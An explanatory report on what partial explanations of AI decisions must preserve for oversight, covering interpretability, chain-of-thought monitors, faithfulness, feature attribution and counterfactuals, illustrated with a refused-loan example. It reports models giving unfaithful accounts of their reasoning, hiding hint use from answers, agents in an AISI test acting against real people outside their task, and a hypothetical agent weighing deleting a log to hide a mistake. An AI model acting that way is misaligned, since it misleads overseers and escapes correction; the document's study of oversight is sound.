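# What a partial explanation of an AI decision must preserve for oversight

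## Why accounts of AI decisions are partial, and what overseers use them for

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a system produced the output it did. This report covers explanations used for oversight, which means approving, correcting, investigating or stopping what an AI system does. An overseer may be a person, such as a loan officer or a safety engineer, or another program. Researchers call an automated overseer a monitor. It is usually a language model that reads another model's actions or reasoning and flags problems.

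AI systems perform far more computation than anyone could read about, so any readable account of a decision is at best a partial explanation. What it states may be true, but it leaves out part of what produced the decision. People disagree about what the account most needs to keep for an overseer. Some say the factors that decided the outcome, some say what would have changed it, and some say the options the system rejected. Others think the answer depends on the overseer's task, or that above all the overseer must be able to check the account.

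### How a language model arrives at an output

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It first turns each token into a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic components. Attention layers move information between token positions, so the numbers for "it" can include information from an earlier noun. Multi-layer perceptrons process information within each position, using large collections of simple units called neurons. Each layer adds its results to these lists. At the end, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

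The neurons in a layer all process the same numbers at once, and later layers receive only the totals. So an output rarely results from a single sequence of steps, as the conclusion of a school proof does. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the same research, the model performs billions of computations for every word it writes. Examining the neurons one by one would not help much, because a typical neuron is involved in several unrelated tasks.

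Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, got around this by building a substitute for part of the model, in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons. A feature is a unit that often responds to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of Texas. The researchers drew graphs of which features influenced which, then tested the graphs by suppressing or swapping features in the real model. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, answered Austin. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and when the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the output changed to Sacramento. The two-step account is therefore true but incomplete, because the model also used a shortcut that skipped the intermediate step.

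The researchers' graphs are partial too. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. They took the model's attention patterns as given, without explaining them. Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words.

### The sum 36 + 59

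When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two sets of features working in parallel. One set estimated the sum, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" feeding a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other set determined only the last digit, but did so exactly, using what was in effect a memorised addition table for single digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

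The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It described the method taught in schools: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, add the tens. They traced the longer conversation too and found the same features behind the 95, so the extra question had not changed the model's method. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain sums by imitating human-written explanations, but having learned to do them separately, through training that rewarded right answers and left the method open.

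The reply is inaccurate as well as incomplete. Its description of the ones digit is roughly right, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1 and adding the tens. Someone who read only the reply would have no reason to doubt it, because the answer is correct and the method described would have produced it.

Several quite different computations could lie behind the statement "I carried the one." *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) analyzes small models trained only on arithmetic, which do pass carries from digit to digit, so the statement would fairly describe them. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized language models that represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helices. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that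 uses circular representations of numbers and also handles questions like which month comes six months after August.

Someone can check whether 95 is correct by doing the sum, but to predict where the model will go wrong, they need to know how it adds. A model that carries digits should make mistakes when it drops a carry. A model that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit should make mistakes when the estimate is off by more than about five, and its answer would then be off by exactly ten.

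### What an overseer gets to see

Few overseers ever look at features. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, sort the material an overseer might have into four access tiers, ordered by how close each lies to the computation:

1. Internal computation: the numbers inside the model as it runs, and the causal pathways through them.
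2. The raw reasoning trace: the text a model writes before its answer or action, also known as its chain of thought.
3. The processed trace: a summary or filtered version that a provider releases in place of the raw one.
4. The user-facing explanation: whatever finally appears in an interface or a report.

The raw trace leaves out part of the computation mainly because a model need not write down its working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. The trace can also contain steps that never took place. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes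 wrote that it had run a calculation, but they found no sign inside the model that it had.

Many customers never receive the raw reasoning trace. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what the large providers offered in May 2026. OpenAI released summaries and a count of the reasoning tokens, but not the reasoning itself. Google displayed the thinking text in its developer console. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models showed no reasoning unless the customer changed a setting. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may drop the hedges, backtracking and self-corrections that a monitor needs to judge how confident the model was, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) supports this concern. Summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning, and a value the model had recalled with hedging could appear in the summary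 as definite.

The explanation written for the user may put clarity, company policy or persuasion ahead of accuracy. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how much information in the raw trace is left out of the answer. He gave 12 open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong option the hint suggested. Young then searched both the trace and the answer for words that would reveal the hint.

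| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

An overseer with only the answers would have seen the hint mentioned in about a third of these cases, and one with the traces in almost nine out of ten. These figures are imprecise. A search for words like "professor" misses paraphrases, and the traces are much longer than the answers, which gives them more room for a match. Young also counted every answer that agreed with the hint, including any that a model would have given without it. Still, length alone seems unlikely to explain the result for GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers. Disclosure also varied with the kind of hint. Models that followed the professor mostly said so in the answer, while those that used the leaked key tended to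 mention it only in the trace.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

An account of an AI decision can misdescribe the computation behind it or be useless to its reader, and Li and colleagues require separate evidence on each of these faults. Faithfulness is the degree to which an account reflects the computation that produced the decision. Li and colleagues count a step in a reasoning trace as faithful only if the model's internal numbers encode the step's content and that encoding helps cause the output. Monitorability also depends on the reader. They call a behaviour monitorable for a given class of monitors if those monitors detect it from the trace or response more accurately than a simple baseline does on held-out test cases. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for how well overseers can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, from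 its actions, outputs and any other evidence.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) does not accept the separation. It holds that a chain of thought is useful for monitoring only if it faithfully reflects how the model reaches its answer. In its account, information flows from the prompt to the trace and from the trace to the answer, but in an unfaithful case it can also flow directly from the prompt to the answer. The trace may then look plausible, and may even correlate with the answer, without representing what produced it. This is a serious concern because if a bad influence travels by the direct route, the trace may read exactly as it would have without that influence, and a monitor that sees only the trace could not detect it.

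But "only if" is too strong, because monitoring can work even when the trace is unfaithful. Claude's story about carrying the one is unfaithful, but a monitor can still catch wrong sums. A trace that mentions a leaked answer key gives a monitor something to act on even if it misstates how much the key mattered. A faithful record can also be useless to a human overseer, as a full printout of a model's internal numbers would be, though no record could be more faithful. Li and colleagues support both points with case studies, one in which a monitor fails despite some evidence that the trace is connected to the computation, and one in which a monitor succeeds although the trace's faithfulness is unproven. Still, the more an overseer depends on the trace alone, the more its faithfulness matters.

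### Why partiality is not a defect in itself

The philosopher David Lewis gives a reason not to treat every partial account as a bad one in his essay "Causal Explanation", in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*. The essay is about events in general, and its example is a car crash. The icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver, the blind corner and the oncoming car together caused the crash, and without any one of them it would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. Each of these has its own causes, going back indefinitely, and they include the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. One person blames the tyre and another the driver's upbringing. On Lewis's view, they disagree only about which part of the causal history matters for the inquiry at hand, not about what that history contains.

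His thesis is that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history." A complete explanation would give the whole of that history, which nobody could know or convey. All feasible answers to a why-question are therefore partial, some more so than others. A questioner can narrow the request, for instance by asking why one thing happened rather than another. An explanation can also say what the history does not contain, without naming a cause. If a head of state dropped dead while a CIA man was present, learning that the CIA man's presence was a coincidence tells us that there was no plot in the history. An overseer often wants this sort of information, for example that an applicant's ethnicity played no part in a decision.

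Explanations can still be bad, and Lewis lists seven ways. The information may be false. It may be true but insufficient, or true only by luck because the explainer had no good reason to believe it. The recipient may already know it, or may want a different sort of information. It may be in a form the recipient can't take in. Or it may leave the recipient's existing false belief uncorrected.

The list includes saying too little, but not incompleteness as such, and how little is too little depends on the case. The item about luck applies with some force to AI systems. If Claude had really carried the one, its reply would have been true, but it would still have come from imitating how people describe addition, so an overseer could not have relied on the next reply. Lewis says that an explanation should address what the recipient wants to know, but he does not rank the parts of a causal history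 in general. Deciding which parts matter for oversight therefore requires asking what overseers are trying to do.

### What overseers do with an account

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Monitoring includes several jobs, so it helps to divide oversight further, into five tasks.

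- Approving an action. An AI agent, meaning a system that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line, proposes a step, and the overseer lets it through or stops it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, describe monitors that block actions before they cause harm. The overseer has one case to consider and little time.
- Judging an answer. The overseer must decide whether a diagnosis, a proof or a piece of code is right. How the model arrived at it matters only so far as it helps to find the error.
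- Detecting misconduct. The output may be fine and the conduct behind it not. The *Technical primer* mentions unauthorised actions and the pursuit of strategies that nobody sanctioned.
- Predicting other cases. An auditor who looks for worrying tendencies before release cares about the decision in hand mainly as a guide to thousands of decisions the model has not made yet.
- Investigating an incident. The harm has happened, there is time to look, and someone has to work out why it happened and what to change.

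AISI has had to do the last of these itself. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, outside the scope of their task. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs the tests, as described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Choosing among remedies like these requires some view of what went wrong, since restricting internet access addresses the agents' opportunity to act, while redesigning the test addresses the task they were given.

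Besides explanations, overseers can examine what a system does, its internal activity and the messages that agents send to one another. An account of a decision is useful only if it gives overseers something they need for their task and can't get from this other evidence.

### A refused loan

A small invented case makes it easier to compare the proposals, because its rules are short enough to write out in full, which is never true of a language model. A bank uses a model to sort loan applications. The model looks at income, missed payments and postcode, and it works like this:

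1. If the applicant's income is at least 30,000 and they have missed at most one payment, the model approves the loan.
2. If not, and the applicant's postcode is not on a certain list, the model refers the case to a loan officer, who decides.
3. If not, and the postcode is on the list, the model refuses the loan.

A bank's model rejects an applicant who earns 25,000, has missed three payments and lives in a listed postcode. The bank's account of the decision reads "income too low, payments missed" and does not mention the postcode.

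Everything in that account is true. The income was below the threshold, the missed payments were over the limit, and the model used both facts. The account is short, and by Lewis's standard it gives real information about the causal history of the refusal. But it leaves out the postcode, and a loan officer would have heard the case of an applicant with the same income and payment record at a different address. Nobody who read the account would learn that the list exists. Most people will feel that the postcode was the wrong thing to leave out. It is difficult to explain why in terms that would also help an overseer decide what to keep when a decision depends on billions of computations and nobody can write down the rules.

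## The case for stating the decisive factors

The bank's account of the refused loan is a fair partial explanation by Lewis's standard. On a stricter view, an explanation should name only what made the difference to the outcome. The philosopher Michael Strevens developed a detailed version of this view, which he calls the kairetic account, after the Greek word *kairos*, a decisive point. In *Depth*, an essay about his book of the same name, Strevens (2011) asks for the least detailed causal story that still makes the event certain, or at least highly probable.

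An account written this way is short, and its omissions are informative. The standard explanation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, assumes that gas molecules never collide. They do collide, but Strevens argues that the false assumption is a way of telling readers that collisions make no difference to whether the law holds. Similarly, an overseer who trusts an account to include everything decisive can infer that whatever it omits made no difference. The bank's account is misleading because it omits the postcode, so a reader will wrongly infer that the postcode made no difference.

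### Strevens's procedure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes how Strevens identifies difference-makers. He starts with a set of true statements that together entail the event, in a derivation that runs from causes to effect. He then removes every statement the entailment doesn't need and replaces the rest with weaker statements that still entail the event. For example, a rock's exact path affects how a window shatters, but most of that detail is unnecessary if the question is only whether the window shattered.

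For the loan, the starting set might be that the applicant earns 25,000, has missed three payments, lives in a particular listed postcode and applied on a Tuesday, together with the model's three rules. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Remove the Tuesday, which none of the rules mentions.
2. Remove the missed payments, because the low income already rules out approval.
3. Weaken "earns 25,000" to "earns less than 30,000", and the particular postcode to "a listed postcode".

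This leaves an income below 30,000, a listed postcode and the rules. Removing the income at step 2 instead would leave more than one missed payment and a listed postcode. Strevens counts a factor as a difference-maker if it appears in any of the finished versions, so income, payments and postcode all qualify. This standard is generous, because the model would still have refused if the applicant had earned more but missed as many payments, or missed fewer payments but earned the same.

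The premise "the income was too low or there were too many missed payments" would be weaker still, and it would still entail the decision. Strevens excludes most either-or premises by requiring cohesion, which means that the different ways of making a premise true must be similar in their underlying physics. A thrown rock and a sonic boom can both break a window, but they are too different to share a premise. Physics is not much help in deciding whether low income and missed payments are similar enough inside a bank's software. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Strevens never fully says how to measure cohesion, generality and accuracy, or how to trade one against another. So two honest people could apply the procedure to the same decision and stop weakening the premises at different points.

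The result also depends on how the explainer describes the event. If the event is "the model did not approve the loan", low income alone guarantees it, and the explanation doesn't need the postcode. The bank's account is enough to explain that event, but it doesn't explain why the model refused the applicant outright instead of sending the case to a loan officer.

Strevens also lets an explainer set some facts aside as background, which he calls a framework. If someone asks why a man survived, given that he had swallowed poison, the poison is background and the antidote made the difference. Strevens ranks explanations that use a framework below those that need none. Potochnik, in *Explanation and Understanding*, replies that scientists use explanations with frameworks all the time, that these are often the better explanations, and that the asker's interests determine what counts as background.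 The other planets affect the orbit of Mars only slightly, so most explanations can ignore them, but someone who wants to know why Mars has its exact orbit may need them.

Potochnik seems right about this, but it creates a difficulty for oversight. A bank that regards its postcode list as settled policy can treat the list as background and honestly report that income and payments decided the case. If what counts as background depends on someone's interests, it should depend on the overseer's.

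### Sufficient reasons

Computer scientists have a version of the idea that is precise enough to calculate with. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of facts about the input that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. More formally, let *f* be the model and *x* the input. A set *S* of features is a sufficient reason for the decision *f*(*x*) if it meets two conditions:

- every input *x′* that agrees with *x* on the features in *S* gets the same decision, so that *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*);
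- no smaller set contained in *S* has this property.

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) introduced the sufficient reason under the name "PI-explanation". Every decision has at least one sufficient reason, because the full set of facts guarantees the decision, and one can remove facts until removing any more would break the guarantee. The loan case has only seven sets of facts to try.

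| Facts held fixed | Does refusal always follow? |
|---|---|
| Low income | No: with an unlisted postcode, the model refers the case |
| Missed payments | No: with an unlisted postcode, the model refers the case |
| Listed postcode | No: with a good income and payment record, the model approves |
| Low income, missed payments | No: with an unlisted postcode, the model refers the case |
| Low income, listed postcode | Yes |
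| Missed payments, listed postcode | Yes |
| All three | Yes, but one fact is superfluous |

The refusal therefore has two sufficient reasons, {income, postcode} and {missed payments, postcode}. The bank's account, in the fourth row, gives two facts that together do not guarantee the refusal, and it omits postcode, which is in both sufficient reasons. It therefore fails the test set by the view that seemed to favour a short list of decisive factors.

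With more features, trying every set soon becomes impractical. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a recursive method that takes one feature at a time. Here, the first feature can be the postcode. A sufficient reason that left it out would have to guarantee refusal whether or not the postcode was listed, but the model never refuses anyone with an unlisted postcode, so every sufficient reason must include it. Once the postcode is fixed as listed, low income and the missed payments are each enough for refusal, which gives the same two sets.

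An overseer can also learn about other cases from sufficient reasons. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) proves that two decisions with a sufficient reason in common must have the same outcome. An auditor who learns that low income and a listed postcode were sufficient for a refusal therefore knows that the model refuses everyone with both. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) uses sufficient reasons to test for bias with respect to protected features, such as ethnicity. If every sufficient reason for a decision contains a protected feature, the decision is biased. If only some do, the decision is not biased, but the model is certain to make a biased decision about someone else. If we count the postcode as protected, perhaps because it is a proxy for ethnicity, the refusal is biased.

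The second half of that test shows the danger of stating only one reason. Suppose the bank adds a rule that refuses anyone with more than five missed payments, and an applicant with six also has a low income and a listed postcode. The missed payments are now one sufficient reason, and {income, postcode} is another. The bank can satisfy the definition by reporting only "missed payments", and the auditor will never learn of the postcode list. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) offers no rule for choosing between reasons, on the ground that any preference would need further assumptions. It also acknowledges that a single reason may be too large to understand when there are many features.

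Listing every reason is rarely practical, because their number can grow exponentially. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* combines them into one formula, the "complete reason". For the original refusal, this is "a listed postcode, and either a low income or missed payments", which is short and leaves out nothing that matters. A program can extract the complete reason quickly if the model is already in a suitable logical form, but large language models are not in such a form.

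The definition is also hard to apply to a language model, because "whatever the other facts are" covers any text that might fill the rest of the prompt. One added sentence, such as an instruction to approve everybody, could reverse the decision, so a set of facts that truly guaranteed it would probably have to include almost the whole prompt. Considering only realistic alternatives could avoid this, but someone has to decide which ones are realistic. If the bank counts only applicants from listed postcodes as realistic, low income alone guarantees refusal and the explanation again omits the postcode.

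### Feature attribution

The methods people use on large models usually don't provide a guarantee. Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, instead compare the input with a baseline, which may be another input or an average over many. SHAP switches features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual ones, in every possible order, and averages each feature's effect on the output across those orders. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients along the way.

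SHAP scores for the loan can be computed by counting a refusal as 1 and any other outcome as 0, with a baseline applicant who has a good income, a clean record and an unlisted postcode. The three features can be switched from the baseline's values to the applicant's in six orders. The postcode changes the outcome to refusal in four of them, the income in one and the missed payments in one, so the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. SHAP therefore ranks the postcode first, unlike the bank's explanation.

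But a ranked list doesn't show how the factors combine. A second bank's model might refuse people at random, adding 2/3 to the probability of refusal for a listed postcode, 1/6 for a low income and 1/6 for missed payments. Our applicant would get the same SHAP scores there. Clearing the missed payments would cut the chance of refusal from certainty to 5/6 at the second bank, but it would change nothing at the first, where the low income and the postcode are enough for a refusal. Sufficient reasons do distinguish the two banks, because the second is certain to refuse only when all three facts hold.

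The scores also change with the baseline. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with a neighbour in the same postcode whose loan the model approved. Income and missed payments now score 1/2 each, and the postcode scores 0. A standard method, correctly applied, then produces the bank's original explanation.

### The US rule on principal reasons

American lenders already have a legal duty to state decisive factors. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must generally give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the "principal reason(s)". It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal standards. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons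 is unlikely to help the applicant, but the lender must disclose every principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car.

The rule has some of the weaknesses of a ranked list. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted, so it may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. Lenders that use scoring systems may also choose how to select the reasons. The commentary suggests looking for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average, and it accepts either the average for applicants who only just passed or the average for all applicants. The two averages can produce different reasons. If most people who only just pass also live in listed postcodes, the first comparison won't pick out the postcode. The bank's notice still looks like a breach, since the postcode turned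 a referral into a refusal, but the choice of comparison gives the bank a possible defence.

CFPB Circular 2023-03 said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist in the sample forms unless the listed reasons were the specific and accurate ones. The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists it. The commentary still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. In July 2026, however, Regulation B lost its "effects test", according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Accurate notices matter more without that test, which could catch rules that look neutral but fall harder on a protected group, as a postcode list might.

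From January 2027, Colorado will instead require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and to give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This disclosure would include the postcode and would help an applicant whose payment record was wrong. But a list of everything the model used doesn't show which items were decisive, and the postcode would be easy to miss among hundreds of inputs.

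### What scores reveal about changed inputs

People often read attribution scores as predictions about what would happen if the input changed. In one study of clinical trials, researchers took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such readings can be no better than guesses. Their theorem has four conditions:

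- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function and its own baseline values.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about.
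- The model may come from a class flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line segments elsewhere.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the first two conditions, and ordinary neural networks meet the fourth. The third is easy to satisfy. Bilodeau and colleagues say the result extends to features with more than a few distinct values.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as income increases. The user looks at the scores and decides by any rule they like. Call the rule's specificity the probability that it correctly accepts "rises", and its sensitivity the probability that it correctly accepts "falls", each measured on whichever model of that kind gives the rule most trouble. Someone who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would have a specificity equal to 1 − sensitivity. The theorem says that for complete and linear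 methods

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

so no way of reading the scores can beat the coin in the worst case.

The proof keeps a model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes the model elsewhere, where some of the baseline lies, to give the income score any chosen value. So for every possible score, there is one model whose output rises with income near the applicant and another whose output falls.

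A worst-case result about SHAP may not hold for the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They tested how well the scores showed whether the output was sensitive to a feature, and whether increasing or decreasing the feature would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and other simple methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. This is good evidence about small networks, but the experiments did not include language models.

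The result doesn't hold for linear models, whose behaviour all these methods recover, or for sufficiently tiny changes, where the gradient is reliable. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and watching what the model does. In their example, a user wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. If the model's output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs will detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That many runs would take little time and compute for a credit model, but a great deal for an AI agent that spends an hour on each task.

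### Are the methods to blame?

A defender of the view can reply that these are faults of SHAP and similar methods, and that an account should still state what made the difference. This reply does answer the theorem, which doesn't apply to sufficient reasons because they are guarantees about what the model does with other inputs. The theorem also doesn't apply to experiments inside a model, such as the one in which Anthropic's researchers swapped Texas features for California ones, because they don't rely on a score.

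The reply does not address the choice of comparison. Strevens's background, the range of realistic applicants, SHAP's baseline and the averages in Regulation B all raise this problem, and in each case a convenient choice can remove the postcode from the decisive factors. A better method won't solve it, because a factor can only make a difference relative to some comparison. An account of decisive factors should therefore include the comparison used, and the overseer should be able to require a different one.

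The reply also does not help an overseer who is worried about a factor that was not decisive this time. Suppose an AI agent considers deleting a log to hide a mistake, finds it lacks permission, and reports the mistake instead. The missing permission decided the outcome, so an account limited to decisive factors could leave out the agent's interest in hiding the mistake, which is what a safety engineer would most want to know.

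Even a correct sufficient reason can mislead someone who wants a different outcome. An applicant who hears that a low income and a listed postcode were enough for refusal may find a better-paid job, apply again and still be refused, because missed payments and the postcode are also enough. To avoid refusal, the applicant has to change at least one factor in every sufficient reason, and moving to an unlisted postcode is the only single change that does this.

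## The case for stating what would have changed the decision

Someone explaining only the decisive factors could say that the AI agent reported its mistake because it lacked permission to delete the log. A safety engineer would learn more from being told that the agent would have deleted the log if it had been given permission. Statements about what would have happened if some fact had been different are called counterfactuals. Many philosophers and computer scientists think counterfactuals are the most important thing for an explanation to contain.

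The philosopher James Woodward developed the best-known theory of this kind. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), he argues that an explanation succeeds if it answers a range of "what if things had been different" questions. One of his examples is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. The field's strength is *E* = *λ*/(2π*ε*₀*r*), where *λ* is the charge per unit length, *r* is the distance from the wire and *ε*₀ is a constant. Anyone with this formula can work out the field at twice the distance or with half the charge, and can see that it makes no difference whether the wire is copper or iron. The law behind the formula also covers a wire bent into a coil.

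Some counterfactuals explain nothing. If the barometer had not fallen, there would probably have been no storm, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Woodward therefore counts only changes that come about through what he calls an intervention. To test whether *X* explains *Y*, an intervention should meet three conditions:

1. It changes *X*, and nothing else is responsible for that change.
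2. It affects *Y*, if at all, only through *X*.
3. It is not correlated with other causes of *Y*.

Turning the barometer's dial by hand meets all three conditions but doesn't stop the storm. The definition uses causal language, so it can't reduce causation to something simpler. But a tester doesn't need to know beforehand whether *X* causes *Y*, only how *X* was changed and what else might be affecting *Y*.

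This theory suits software well because anyone who can run the bank's model can copy an application, change only the income field and run the model again. Anthropic's researchers intervened inside a model by swapping its Texas features for California ones.

### Explanatory depth

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use the same idea to say when one explanation is deeper than another. An explanation is deeper if the generalisation it relies on stays correct under a wider range of interventions. For example, a gardener might predict a plant's height by adding fixed amounts for each litre of water and each scoop of fertiliser. This explains a little, but it fails if someone pours the whole season's water on the plant on the last day. A theory of the plant's physiology should still hold in that case, so it gives a deeper explanation.

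According to Hitchcock and Woodward, perhaps the most fundamental way to make an explanation deeper is to include something that the shallower explanation leaves in the background. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to its duration, but it works only near the Earth's surface. Newton's theory takes the planet's mass and radius into account, so it also works on Mars.

The bank's account of the refused loan is shallow in the same way. "Income too low, payments missed" relies on the generalisation that the model refuses people with low incomes or several missed payments, which is correct only in listed postcodes. Adding the postcode makes it correct for every applicant. By this measure, leaving out the postcode makes the account shallower, even if the bank regards its list as settled policy.

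An explainer can't decide what to leave out by depth alone, though. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, objects that on this measure fundamental physics always gives the deepest explanation, because its laws hold under more changes than those of any other science. The equivalent for a language model would be a full copy of its internal numbers. In principle, that copy would be enough to work out the effect of any change to the input, but nobody could read it. Weslake accepts that Woodward never claimed depth was the only merit of an explanation. Still, an overseer with ten minutes needs something besides depth to decide which changes to hear about.

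### Finding the nearest changed input

One popular approach is to report the smallest change that would have produced a different result. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a borrower who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received one on £45,000. The borrower can use this information without understanding the model, and the lender doesn't need to reveal how the model works.

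A computer can search for such a change. Let *f* be the trained model, *x* the applicant's data and *y′* the output the applicant wants. The program looks for a changed input *x′* that minimises

*λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*).

The first term is large when the output misses the target, and the second is large when *x′* is far from the real data. The program finds the best *x′*, raises the weight *λ* and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. The same kind of optimisation trains neural networks, except that here the model stays fixed and the input changes. Starting from different points can produce several counterfactuals.

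The result depends heavily on the distance *d*. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by its typical spread in the data, then adding up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature *k* from its own median. They illustrate the need for some such adjustment with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction. The researchers asked what would have made the prediction average. With no adjustment for spread, the nearest answer included a grade average of −1.6. With an adjustment, it was a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

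### The smallest changes that undo the refusal

The loan model uses only three facts, so we don't need an optimiser. In this table, changing a fact means giving the applicant a good income, a clean payment record or an unlisted postcode.

| Facts changed | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Income | Still refused |
| Missed payments | Still refused |
| Postcode | Referred to a loan officer |
| Income, missed payments | Approved |
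| Income, postcode | Referred, but the change of income is superfluous |
| Missed payments, postcode | Referred, but the change of payments is superfluous |
| All three | Approved, but the change of postcode is superfluous |

Two of these changes count as smallest changes, because undoing any part of either brings the refusal back. Changing {postcode} leads to referral, and changing {income, missed payments} leads to approval. The second qualifies even though it involves more facts.

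The refusal had two sufficient reasons, {income, postcode} and {missed payments, postcode}. Each of the smallest changes shares at least one fact with both. Mathematicians call a set that does this a hitting set, and a minimal one if it contains nothing superfluous. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the smallest changes are always the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, and the other way round. Write **A** for the collection of all sufficient reasons for a decision, **C** for the collection of all smallest changes that can undo it, and MHS for the operation of finding every minimal hitting set. Then

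**C** = MHS(**A**) and **A** = MHS(**C**).

The first equation holds because, as in the loan case, a successful change must touch every sufficient reason. Conversely, if a change touches every sufficient reason, the facts left alone no longer guarantee the decision, so some new values for the changed facts will produce a different one.

Anyone with a complete list of sufficient reasons can therefore work out all the smallest changes, and vice versa. The choice between them matters only when there is no room for a complete list, and smallest changes then have the advantage of being shorter. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, explained 3,755 decisions by tree-based models trained on 21 datasets. The sufficient reasons they found averaged nine features and the smallest changes averaged two, with at least half of those changes involving a single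 feature. For small neural networks, the averages were twenty and two.

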